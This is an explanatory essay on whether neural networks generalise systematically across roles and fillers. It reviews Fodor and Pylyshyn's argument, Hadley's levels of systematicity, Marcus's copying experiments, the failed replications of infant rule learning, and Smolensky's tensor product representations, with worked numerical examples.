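# Whether neural networks generalise systematically across roles, and what this means for their reliability in new situations

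## Roles, fillers and systematic generalisation

Systematic generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of familiar parts. Anyone who understands "cats chase dogs" will also understand "dogs chase cats" on hearing it for the first time. Researchers have disputed since 1988 whether neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, can learn to generalise like this. The answer affects how far people can rely on such programs in new situations, because no set of training examples contains every combination that will turn up in use.

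### Who chases whom

"Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words but describe different events. A role is a position in a structure, such as the subject of a sentence, the second item of a list or the value of a variable. A filler is the item that occupies a role. In the first sentence, "cats" fills the subject role and "dogs" fills the object role. In the second, the roles are reversed. Binding means recording which filler occupies which role. It also matters outside language, as in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 share all their parts but give different results.

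A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training usually begins with random weights, and nobody writes in a rule about subjects and objects. For each of a great many examples, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. Each layer between input and output produces a list of numbers called a hidden vector, which encodes the input at that stage.

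Current large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps a hidden vector for every word (or piece of a word) in the text and updates it layer by layer using a mechanism called attention. For each word, attention computes how relevant the other available words are and mixes in information from their vectors in proportion to that relevance, so the vector for "chase" can take up information from "cats". Transformers also receive information about word order, but order is only a clue to role, because the chaser can come last, as in "dogs are chased by cats".

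In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" to show why binding is a problem for vectors. If a sentence is encoded as the sum of its word vectors, both sentences get the same encoding, because addition ignores order. For example, with made-up vectors [1, 3] for "cats", [2, 0] for "chase" and [4, 1] for "dogs", both sentences sum to [7, 4]. Any later step that works from [7, 4] alone cannot recover who did the chasing.

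One repair is to give "cats as subject" and "cats as object" two unrelated vectors. The sums then differ, which partly solves the binding problem. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work this way, because the scheme needs a separate vector for every word in every position. The other repair is to keep one vector per filler and one per role and join them by a fixed operation. A well-studied example is the tensor product, a way of multiplying two vectors. Both schemes can encode every sentence in the training data, but they differ on combinations that the data lack.

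### One missing combination

A small language with 100 nouns and two roles, subject and object, has 200 noun–role pairs. If we delete every training sentence in which "hedgehog" is the object but keep those in which it is the subject, "hedgehog as object" becomes a held-out combination, a pairing deliberately removed so that it can serve as a test. The test sentence is "the dog chases the hedgehog". Coverage, the share of possible items that the training data contain, is 199 out of 200 for pairs and complete for nouns and roles.

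A learner that stores pairs has 200 independent entries and has filled 199 of them. Its entry for "hedgehog as subject" doesn't help it fill the last one, because the two entries are unconnected. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, makes this argument about an early type of network with a separate output unit for each word in each position. If John is never the subject in training, the unit for "John as subject" gets only examples in which it should be off. The data don't determine the boundary between "off" and "on" for that unit, and the weights that set this boundary are independent of those for every other unit.

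A learner that stores nouns and roles separately needs 102 entries, one for each of the 100 nouns and one for each of the two roles, and it has learned them all. It learned "hedgehog" from sentences where hedgehogs are subjects, and "object" from sentences where the other 99 nouns are objects. It can combine "hedgehog" with "object" if it joins nouns to roles in the same way for every noun.

Real networks often fall between these two learners. They tend to give similar vectors to words with similar uses, so a network may handle "hedgehog" as an object because it handles "squirrel" as one. Phillips does not count such successes as systematicity, arguing that systematicity depends on sentence structure rather than on similarity between words. The objection matters even to someone who only wants correct answers, because a guess based on similarity is less reliable when the new word is less like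 the familiar ones.

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans about a toy language with 10 names and 10 predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while another has learned the 20 parts and a rule for joining them. Both understand all 100 sentences, so nobody could tell them apart using those sentences alone. Then both learn a new sentence, Fz, which contains a new name, z. The speaker who knows the parts can now understand Gz and Hz as well, while the other has learned only Fz.

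### How combinations outgrow parts

With 200 pairs to store, the pair learner's approach looks affordable. It stops looking so once whole sentences are at stake. As Frank (2006), in *Learn more by training less*, notes, *m* nouns and *m* verbs in the pattern noun–verb–noun give *m*³ sentences. Longer patterns grow much faster:

| Pattern | Vocabulary | Word–position pairs | Possible sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
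| Noun–verb–noun | 10 nouns, 10 verbs | 30 | 1,000 |
| Noun–verb–noun | 100 nouns, 100 verbs | 300 | 1,000,000 |
| Two such clauses joined by "and" | 1,000 nouns, 1,000 verbs | 6,000 | 10¹⁸ |

The last row comes from *Lack of combinatorial productivity in language processing with simple recurrent networks* (van der Velde, van der Voort van der Kleij and de Kamps, 2004), which gives the example "John loves dogs and Mary loves cats", with 1,000 choices for each of six words. People can understand practically any sentence in this set, including the implausible ones. Given "houses eat furniture", they can answer "What eats furniture?", so they cannot be relying on the event being familiar or plausible.

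Van der Velde and colleagues also calculate how many training sentences a network would need. An influential early network learned from roughly 1 to 10 per cent of the sentences on which its performance was judged. The same share of 10¹⁸ possible sentences would be at least 10¹⁶. The training set could be much smaller if the vocabulary were split into 100 groups of ten nouns and ten verbs, and each training sentence used words from only one group. Each group yields a million sentences, so training on a tenth of them from every group would take 10 million sentences in total. That is at least a billion times fewer, but it is enough only if the network can handle sentences that mix words from different groups.

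In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) predict that the amount of data a learner needs will grow in proportion to the number of concepts if the learner is systematic, but exponentially if it is unsystematic and the grammar lets concepts combine freely.

All the sentences in the table are short. Correctly handling structures longer or deeper than any in the training data is a different ability, called productivity. An example is handling "cats chase dogs that chase mice that chase beetles" after training on sentences with at most one "that". Systematic generalisation over a fixed set of patterns covers a huge but finite number of sentences, whereas productivity has no upper limit. Van der Velde and colleagues use "combinatorial productivity" for what Frank calls systematicity, which is also the sense used here.

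### Hadley's three levels

A combination can be more or less new. In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, Hadley (1992) distinguished three degrees of systematicity by how far the test sentences depart from the training data. "Connectionist" is an older term for work with neural networks. The scheme is usually cited with the date of Hadley's better-known 1994 article.

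**Weak systematicity** is the ability to handle new sentences that have the same structure as training sentences and use each word only in positions where it appeared in training. In Frank's example, the network learns from "boy sees girl" and "dog chases cat" and must then handle "boy chases cat". The sentence is new, but "boy" has been a subject before and "cat" an object.

**Quasi-systematicity** adds embedded clauses, as in Hadley's example "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom". The training data must contain sentences with the same structure as the whole sentence, and others with the same structure as the embedded clause. For each word in the embedded clause, the data must also include a simple sentence with that word in the same position. A learner that is only quasi-systematic needs something like "Jane saw Tom" before it can handle Tom as the object of the embedded clause.

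A network has **strong systematicity** if it can handle words in positions they never occupied in training. For example, it can handle "girl sees boy" when no training sentence has "girl" as subject or "boy" as object. The hedgehog test checks for this ability. The 1992 definition required only simple sentences. According to Frank, the 1994 definition also requires the network to handle embedded clauses with words in new positions.

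Hadley held that people reach the strong level early in life. In one example, a girl's mother points to an animal at the zoo and says "this is an otter". Minutes later the girl says that this otter is chasing the other one, using the new word as a subject although she has never heard it in that role.

The levels matter because a test can look harder than it is. St. John and McClelland trained a network to interpret sentences built from 10 nouns and 10 verbs, in active or passive form. Of the 2,000 possible sentences, it trained on 1,750 and correctly interpreted 97 per cent of the other 250. Hadley pointed out that each noun fills each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. A noun would be missing from a position in training only if all 200 fell among the 250 test sentences, which is almost impossible if the selection was random, as Hadley inferred it was. The result is therefore evidence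 of weak systematicity but not of strong systematicity. The same is true of any randomly chosen test set when training covers this much of the possible sentences, so later tests such as COGS deliberately leave particular word–role pairs out of training.

A proper test of strong systematicity has to withhold many words, not just one. Hadley and Hayward (1995), in *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning*, require that a significant fraction of the vocabulary be missing from some position in the training sentences, at every depth of embedding. In their experiment, eight of the twelve nouns appeared in only one of the two positions during training, and the network then interpreted thousands of sentences with those nouns in the other position. But the network was built with units for roles and binding, so the result is weak evidence about networks that have to learn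 these through training.

Vegner and colleagues conjecture that weak systematicity brings no productivity, quasi-systematicity brings some, and strong systematicity brings full productivity. The claim about the weak level follows from Hadley's wording, since a longer sentence has no counterpart of the same structure in the training data. The claim about the strong level is less certain. It requires at least the 1994 definition, because a network could be strongly systematic in the 1992 sense without ever processing an embedded clause.

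### In and out of distribution

Machine-learning researchers describe the same issue more generally, in terms of the training distribution, which is the range of cases the training data came from and how often each occurs. A new case is in distribution if it is drawn from that distribution, and out of distribution otherwise. But, as *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) notes, which label applies depends on which aspects of the distribution one considers.

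Whether a sentence is in distribution depends on how the training data are described. For example, the training data might include the noun "hedgehog", but never as an object. "The dog chases the hedgehog" is then in distribution if the data are described as a list of nouns with their frequencies, because "dog" and "hedgehog" are both on the list. It is also in distribution if the data are described as a list of sentence patterns. But it is out of distribution if they are described as a list of noun–role pairs, because "hedgehog as object" has a frequency of zero.

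*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) turns this ambiguity into a recipe for building tests. It separates atoms, the parts, from compounds, the combinations, and asks for a test set whose atoms are distributed as in training while its compounds differ as much as possible. If the test also changed how common each word was, a failure might come from rare words and have nothing to do with combining them. The measure of difference for atoms is

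D = 1 − Σₖ √(pₖqₖ),

where pₖ is the share of atom k in the training data and qₖ its share in the test data. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose that 50 of the 100 nouns appear only as subjects in training and the other 50 only as objects, all equally often, and that the test reverses this. Each noun has a share of 1/100 on both sides, so D is 0 for nouns. No noun–role pair occurs on both sides, so the same formula gives 1 for pairs. The recommended tests come close to this extreme, with D for atoms at no more than 0.02.

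The idea also applies to tasks without grammar. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), each input names a series of operations and then gives the data to which the model must apply them in order. Each test item uses a series of operations that never occurs in training, but its data come from the training distribution, so only the series is out of distribution.

A claim that a model works out of distribution is incomplete unless it specifies how the new data differ from the training data. Farquhar and Gal distinguish four meanings of the term in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* and warn that people may believe they have made progress on the general problem when the progress holds only in limited cases. Vegner and colleagues stress that outsiders generally do not know what a large language model's training data contained, so they cannot tell whether a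 given combination was new to it.

### Behaviour and representation

Everything so far concerns behavioural systematicity, which is systematic generalisation in a model's outputs. Hidden vectors have representational systematicity if they are built from reusable parts for roles and fillers. Vegner and colleagues insist on the distinction because Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument, which opened the dispute, was about representations, while most tests since then have measured behaviour.

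A neural network can pass a test of new combinations by using a shortcut that happens to work on that test. Vegner and colleagues give a similar example from research on animals. To find out whether animals grasp the relation "same", experimenters show a pair of matching shapes and ask the animal to pick another matching pair. Some animals succeed, but later experiments showed that certain species were responding to how varied a set of items was and had no grasp of the relation.

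An observer who looks only at a network's wrong answers can also mistakenly conclude that it never separated roles from fillers. Its early layers may keep the two apart while a later stage fails to use the separation.

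## The view that networks need symbols built in

The oldest view in the dispute is that systematic thought requires symbols, so a neural network can account for it only by containing a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) is the classic statement of this view. Marcus's *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) added an argument about what networks can learn from examples.

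In this debate, a symbol is a reusable part that contributes the same thing wherever it appears, like *x* in algebra. A symbol system combines symbols into complex representations and operates on them according to their form. For example, it can infer P from "P and Q", whatever P and Q are.

### Why abilities come in clusters

The argument starts from the observation that anyone who speaks English and understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". By contrast, a traveller with a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because learning one entry in a phrase book teaches nothing about the others.

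Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the point from sentences to thoughts. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, then anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They expect the same of animals, and would find it strange if an animal could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. They call a mind made up of unconnected abilities "punctate" and hold that such minds do not occur.

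Constituents explain this connection between the two thoughts about John and the girl. If the thoughts have the same parts, joined by the same rule, anyone who can think one already has everything the other requires. The parts must also keep their meanings from one thought to the next. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with the idiom "kicked the bucket", because the words don't keep their usual meanings in it.

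The networks of the 1980s had no such constituents. A unit, or a pattern of activity across units, represented an item as a whole, and a network with a unit for "a loves b" might or might not have one for "b loves a". One proposal gave the network separate units for "John as agent" and "John as patient" (the one acted upon). Fodor and Pylyshyn object that these two units are no more related to each other than either is to a unit for "has a handle". Such a network corresponds to the pair learner in the hedgehog example.

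Reasoning raises the same problem. A network can be able to infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". The architecture also allows a mind that can simplify only premises with an odd number of parts, or only premises it acquired on a particular day. If real minds never have gaps like these, a theory that permits them all doesn't explain why.

The argument relies on systematicity, which is a weaker premise than productivity because short sentences are enough to establish it. Defenders of networks had already questioned productivity. They pointed out that people struggle with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and doubted that an unlimited capacity for nested sentences was essential to human thought.

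### Explanation and behaviour

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that engineers could build every network with both units. But they argue that a theory of the mind must also explain what mechanism makes every mind turn out that way, and the only such mechanism they knew of was a symbol system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn ask what explains systematicity. They never denied that a network can be made to behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker who had memorised the list would make no mistakes, but memorisation wouldn't explain why every speaker should know all four sentences and none should know only three.

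This makes the 1988 argument hard to refute with test scores. A network that handles every held-out combination has shown that it can be systematic, but it might have succeeded only because its training data happened to be suitable. If the way a network is built guarantees the right answer, the guarantee covers combinations that nobody has tested, but without one, each success is evidence mainly about similar cases.

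### The dilemma for networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks that run symbol systems. They compared such networks to the VAX, a computer of the time. Electrically, a VAX is a mesh of simple elements that pass excitation to one another, but it processes data by following an ordinary program. A brain might likewise be a network that runs a symbol system. A network model would then describe how the brain carries out symbolic operations, much as a circuit diagram does for a computer, and the theory of thought itself would not change.

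If a network's representations lack constituents, the network doesn't explain systematicity. If they have constituents and the network's operations respond to them, it merely implements a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn also consider a compromise that keeps the constituents but lets only association act on them, so that one representation leads to another because the two have often occurred together. They compare a theorist who does this to someone "having the can but not the opener". A more modest position is that networks explain only some abilities, such as drawing statistical inferences.

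Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn wrote that no serious proposal existed for putting constituents into networks. Paul Smolensky agreed that networks are not automatically systematic, but he proposed representing constituents as tensor products of roles and fillers.

The argument depends heavily on the word "merely", which expresses a judgement about what counts as a new theory in psychology. Someone who wants a reliable machine has no reason to share that judgement, and would welcome a network that had learned to implement a symbol system.

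### Is language systematic?

Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, denies a premise that everyone else had taken for granted, which Johnson formulates as the rule that any two expressions in the same grammatical category can replace each other in any sentence and leave it grammatical. English breaks this rule constantly. We can say "John put his gear down" but not "John put his gear", and "John stowed his gear" but not "John stowed his gear down". We can say "the men each read the book" but not "the men every read the book". We can also say "Alice showed Martha the book" but not "Alice described Martha the book", apparently because of where the stress falls in the two verbs.

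If we split a category every time two of its members behave differently, the rule becomes true by definition and we learn nothing about English from it. This is the problem with saving the rule by assigning "put" and "stow" to different categories.

The objection succeeds against the general rule but is weaker against the 1988 argument, because Johnson's rule is about which sentences are grammatical, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn are concerned with what people can understand and think. Johnson notes that "the child seems sleeping" has a clear meaning although it is ungrammatical. Fodor and Pylyshyn also say that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are, and their argument needs only that abilities come in clusters, which is compatible with exceptions like "put" and "stow". The examples still matter for testing, because a learner that swapped verbs freely would get English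 wrong, so a fair test has to use combinations that the language allows.

### Are symbol systems systematic?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa and others have objected that symbol systems do not have to be systematic either. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede the point and show how to construct an exception. For example, a symbol system might have the names "Ann", "Bill" and "Claire" and the relation "introduced … to …". Ordinarily, any name can fill any of the three positions. If a rule allows only "Ann" in the first position, the system can represent "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Bill introduced Ann to Claire", although it has all the parts. Having constituents therefore does not guarantee systematicity, and the theory must also assume that the rules treat all names alike.

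Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that symbol systems are systematic "by default", because an exception requires a more complicated rule, which would need justification. In a list, by contrast, leaving out an entry takes no extra work. But this shows only that systematic symbol systems are simpler than unsystematic ones, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for a mechanism that makes punctate minds impossible.

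Steven Phillips and William Wilson used category theory, a branch of mathematics that characterises objects by the maps between them. As Goodale and Mascarenhas describe it, they were trying to identify exactly those symbolic theories that have to be systematic. A basic construction called the product shows how a definition can require systematicity. Let P be a set of ordered pairs of names drawn from {a, b}, with one map that gives the first name in each pair and another that gives the second. P is the product only if, for any set Z with two maps of its own into {a, b}, exactly one map from Z to P agrees with both. Suppose Z has a single member, which its first map sends to b and its second to a. If P lacked the pair (b, a), no map from Z to P would agree with both. The same argument applies to the other pairs, so P must contain all four, and a system that lacks any of them does not qualify.

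This condition rules out gaps by definition, but it leaves open why minds should be built on products rather than on some set with a pair missing. It also doesn't require symbols, so a network that met it would be just as systematic as a symbol system.

### Copying even numbers

Marcus accepts that networks can represent rules, since suitable weights exist, but argues that the usual training does not find those weights. *The Algebraic Mind*, a later book by Marcus, gives a compact version of the main example in its chapter *Relations between Variables* (2003). A network is trained to copy four binary digits, using 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and is then tested on 1111. People whom Marcus asked informally expected the answer 1111. But every training number ends in 0, and is therefore even, and the network generally answers 1110.

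The reason lies in the training rule. This network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a layer of hidden units in between, but the problem is easiest to see if the inputs connect directly to the outputs. After each example, every weight changes by

Δw = −ηδx.

Here x is the activity of the unit where the connection starts, and η is a small positive number that sets the step size. The error signal δ belongs to the unit where the connection ends. For an output unit with output y and target t, δ is (y − t)·y(1 − y), which is positive when the output is too high.

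Suppose η is 0.5 and the last output unit gives 0.6 when it should give 0. Then δ is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The weight from an input that is on (x = 1) falls by 0.5 × 0.144 = 0.072. The weight from the last input never changes, because that input is off (x = 0) in every training example.

Meanwhile the last output unit always has the target 0, so every correction pushes its output down until it gives roughly 0 for any input. When the network receives 1111, the last input is on for the first time, but its weight still has its random starting value, which is usually too small to make a difference.

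The other three output units have learned to copy, but this does not help the last one, because no other output unit appears in the formula for its weights. Phillips's argument about "John as subject" depends on the same independence between output units. Adding hidden layers does not solve the problem, because each output unit must still learn its own connections from the hidden units they share.

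Marcus ran the experiment with ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 of them learned to copy every one. A network trained only on the even numbers gave odd numbers a final 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference. As Marcus stresses, the network's inference is mathematically reasonable, since the last digit was 0 in every training example, but it isn't the inference people make.

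The same thing happens with words. Marcus trained a network to predict the next word in sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a". It did not predict "blicket". Extra training sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket" made the word familiar but did not help. The network had learned to produce "blicket" after "sniffs the" but not after "is a", so "blicket" after "is a" was a held-out combination, much like the hedgehog example.

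Further training can undo a correct generalisation. In one network's training data, "Susan" and "Mary" had appeared in the same contexts, so the network predicted both names about equally after "John blickets". Marcus then trained it on "John blickets Susan" alone, and its prediction of "Mary" weakened. A person who heard that sentence many times would not conclude that John was less able to blicket Mary.

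### What the argument assumes

The failure depends on each digit or word having its own units. *Relations between Variables* describes a network with a single input unit and a single output unit, whose activity can take any numerical value. If the output equals the weight times the input, a weight of 1 copies every number, including numbers that were not in the training data. Marcus considers this network an implementation of a rule because it can do little more than multiply its input by a constant. It could not learn arbitrary pairings, such as the names and numbers in a telephone directory.

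A second assumption is that the learning rule is local, meaning that each weight changes using only information available at its own connection. The standard training algorithm is local in this sense.

The argument also assumes that the test involves a feature absent from training. Critics suggested representing each word by many shared features, so that a new word would be a new combination of familiar features. Marcus answers that some new items will always have new features, and that sharing features creates a binding problem. Suppose that units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. To name both of Penny's children, Arthur and Victoria, the network turns on all four units, but it would turn on the same four to name Penny and Mike.

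Finally, the argument assumes that different positions do not share weights. One critic proposed a network that slides along the number and copies one digit at a time through the same connection. This network works, but Marcus replies that it carries out the symbolic instruction "copy each digit until none is left".

Transformers also share weights, using the same ones at every position in a text. When a transformer reads the digits one by one, training on 1s in earlier places also adjusts the weights that handle a final 1. This makes the copying rule easier to learn, but the transformer could still fit the data by using its information about position to learn that the last digit is always 0.

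Part of the problem also survives in the output layer. There, each word v in the vocabulary has its own list of weights, uᵥ. The transformer multiplies uᵥ by the current hidden vector h to get a score, then converts the scores of all the words into probabilities. Training changes the weights by

Δuᵥ = −η(pᵥ − tᵥ)h,

where pᵥ is the probability given to v, and tᵥ is 1 if v really is the next word and 0 otherwise. If v never comes next in a certain kind of context, tᵥ is always 0 there, and each update to these weights lowers v's score in that context. "Mary" faded after "John blickets" for the same reason.

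Attention can get around this problem by carrying information about an earlier "blicket" into h, which raises that word's score. If a transformer learns to do this in the same way for many words, it can do it for "blicket" too. Today's chatbots easily complete "a blicket is a", partly because they split unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, which leaves few outputs wholly untrained. For transformers, then, the argument shows only that training is not guaranteed to find the general solution.

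### The evidence from infants

The argument counts against networks as models of the mind only if people generalise where these networks do not. Adults do generalise in this way. When told that "W X H" becomes "H X W" and "H K X" becomes "X K H", they turn "S O C" into "C O S", and they can do the same with squiggles that aren't letters. Marcus also cites an experiment by Michael Tomasello and Raquel Olguin, in which children under 23 months heard a made-up noun only as a subject and then used it as an object. This is close to Hadley's strong systematicity.

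In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported a similar ability in seven-month-olds. Infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable sequences with either an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", or an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". They then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the 16 infants attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern. In a second experiment, which controlled for the sounds of the consonants, 15 of 16 did so, as did all 16 in a third, which compared AAB with ABB. The researchers concluded that infants can learn rules over variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first".

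Even taken at face value, the result supports a narrower conclusion. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* points out that all the patterns involve a repeated syllable, so a mechanism that detects repetition might be enough. The third experiment was meant to address this by comparing AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, but infants could have told them apart by whether the last two syllables matched. *Relations between Variables* mentions pilot data in which infants also distinguished AAB from BAB, which both end in two different syllables. Still, noticing where a repetition falls requires much less than handling arbitrary roles and fillers.

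More seriously, the effect itself may not be real. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, repeated the study closely at several centres. FORRT's *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed because the infants looked equally long at both kinds of pattern. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, then ran a much larger study with newly designed syllables. Thirty laboratories tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months. The main analysis, which covered 650 of them, found no significant difference in looking times, and a Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence of no effect. Thirty of the 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning. Age, experimental method and whether infants were growing up with one language or several made no significant difference.

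Earlier research had looked more favourable. Visser and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 91 studies with an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the original experiments. But they note that meta-analyses tend to give larger effects than preregistered multi-laboratory studies.

Looking time is an indirect measure, and infants might learn a pattern without it affecting how long they look. Even so, the 1999 study is no longer good evidence that seven-month-olds learn abstract rules. The even-number argument does not depend on the study, because adults and toddlers do generalise in ways that the networks of the 1990s did not. Losing the study does more to weaken the claim that the machinery has to be built in from the start, because that claim was supported by finding the ability so early in life, whereas adults could have learned the ability over many years.

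## The view that vectors can carry roles and fillers

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to explain systematicity or merely implement a symbol system. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) looked for an alternative to both. He thought researchers who ignored symbols would throw away much of what they knew about language and reasoning. Using networks only to implement symbol systems might add speed and tolerance of hardware faults, but he expected the results to be "just as brittle" as other symbolic programs.

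The proposal was that vectors would encode symbolic structure, but the network would process them without symbolic rules. For example, a vector might encode the whole grammatical analysis of a sentence. Many weighted connections would then act on that vector simultaneously, as in any other network, with no list of rules applied step by step. This requires a way to encode in a vector which filler occupies which role.

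### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, had already outlined the method at a conference in 1987. The tensor product of a filler vector f and a role vector r, written f ⊗ r, is a matrix, which is a table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in f times the j-th number in r. The tensor product representation (TPR) of a structure is the sum of these matrices over all its filler–role pairs:

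T = Σ f ⊗ r.

For example, let cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. In the table below, a slash separates the two rows of each matrix.

| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Filler ⊗ subject | 1, 1 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 1, 1 |
| Filler ⊗ object | 0, 0 / 1, −1 | 1, −1 / 0, 0 |
| Sum (T) | 1, 1 / 1, −1 | 1, −1 / 1, 1 |

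The two sentences now have different encodings, although each is still a simple sum.

Recovering a filler from T is called unbinding. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", we take the dot product of each row of T with the subject vector, which means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The first row gives 1×1 + 1×1 = 2 and the second gives 1×1 + (−1)×1 = 0. We then divide (2, 0) by the dot product of the subject vector with itself, which is 2, to get (1, 0), the vector for cats. For the other sentence, the same steps give (0, 1), the vector for dogs.

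This works because each filler comes back multiplied by the dot product of its own role with the role we ask about. The dot product of the subject and object roles is 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0, so when we ask about the subject, the object's filler is multiplied by zero.

The calculation is the same for every filler. If hedgehog = (0.5, 2), then hedgehog ⊗ object is the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (2, −2), and unbinding the object role returns (0.5, 2), even if hedgehog has never filled that role before. A system with binding and unbinding built in can therefore store and recover any held-out combination of a known filler and a known role.

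Ordinary networks have neither operation built in, and in 1990 Smolensky thought the learning methods of the time were too weak to find such encodings on their own. McCoy and colleagues now report that ordinary networks, including large language models, learn vectors that TPRs approximate closely.

A TPR doesn't guarantee that a network will learn systematically. If every filler vector and every role vector has a single 1 and otherwise 0s, each product also has a single 1. Every filler–role pair then has its own number, and the network works like the pair learner from the hedgehog example. If the vectors instead have many nonzero numbers, different pairs share numbers, so training on one pair also affects how the network handles others. Smolensky adds that similar roles can have similar vectors, so that a network can apply what it has learned about one role to a similar one.

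### When roles overlap

If two role vectors are similar, reading out the filler of one also picks up some of the other's filler. Suppose that subject = (1, 0) and object = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. "Cats chase dogs" is now 1, 0 / 0.6, 0.8. If we read out the subject by taking dot products with (1, 0), we get (1, 0.6), which is cats plus 0.6 of dogs. Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion. For role vectors of length 1, its size is the dot product of the two roles, here 0.6.

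A system that chooses the word closest to (1, 0.6) will still answer "cats", but intrusions add up. If dogs also fill a third role, such as recipient, that overlaps with subject by the same amount, the result is cats plus 1.2 of dogs, and the system answers "dogs". Interference therefore tends to make the system name something that is in the sentence but put it in the wrong role.

The subject can be read out more carefully. Smolensky proves that unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Each role then has an unbinding vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other. The subject's unbinding vector is (1, −0.75), and it returns (1, 0.6 − 0.6) = (1, 0), which is exactly the vector for cats.

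Exact unbinding is more sensitive to noise, though. The vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so it magnifies random errors in T by a quarter. If the dot product of the two roles were 0.99 instead of 0.6, the errors would be magnified about sevenfold. Exact unbinding is also impossible when there are more roles than numbers in a role vector, because the roles cannot then be linearly independent.

Smolensky calculates what happens when the role vectors are random and the system reads them out by simple dot products. With N numbers in each role vector, the average size of an intrusion is about

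√(2 / (π(N − 1))).

For N = 100 this is 0.08, and the intrusions together become as large as the correct filler at about 13 pairs. For N = 10,000 that happens at about 126 pairs, so making the role vectors a hundred times longer raises capacity only about tenfold. Smolensky considers these estimates very conservative because intrusions partly cancel out in practice.

Many networks of the 1980s gave each role its own set of units. A network with four sets can store four letters perfectly but has nowhere to put a fifth. A tensor product representation (TPR) has no such cut-off, but each added role-filler pair makes all the others a little harder to read. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation.

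### Smaller relatives

Tensor product representations (TPRs) get large quickly. If each filler vector and each role vector has 1,000 numbers, the representation has a million. When a clause is itself the filler of a role in a larger sentence, the encoding needs a product of three vectors and has a billion numbers.

Holographic reduced representations avoid this growth by summing the entries of f ⊗ r along its diagonals, which wrap round at the edges of the matrix. The result is only as long as the original filler vector, so it can itself be used as a filler. But the summing loses information. If the vectors have a thousand entries each, it reduces a million entries to a thousand. Unbinding therefore returns a noisy copy of the filler, which the system has to compare with a list of known fillers.

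Gayler uses the name "vector symbolic architectures" for a family of methods that encode roles and fillers in vectors, and traces them all back to Smolensky's tensor product representations (TPRs). McCoy and colleagues note that one can obtain every major member of the family by computing a TPR and then applying a linear transformation to it. A test that detects TPRs in a network, allowing for such a transformation, therefore cannot identify which member the network uses.

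### Three views of symbols

McCoy and colleagues distinguish three positions on how networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists hold that theories of the mind don't need symbols, because the real explanation is in units, weights and learning. *Commentary on Anderson and Lebiere* defends a mild version, in which symbolic thought is real but emerges from other processes, and symbolic models only sometimes approximate it. Implementationalists such as Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one.

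Smolensky's own position is limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but in practice only approximate them. The interference formula gives one example. A symbol system would return exactly "cats", but a network that reads out random roles by dot products returns "cats" plus a small amount of "dogs", which shrinks towards zero as the vectors get longer. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the relevant limit concerns network size, amount of training, numerical precision or something else.

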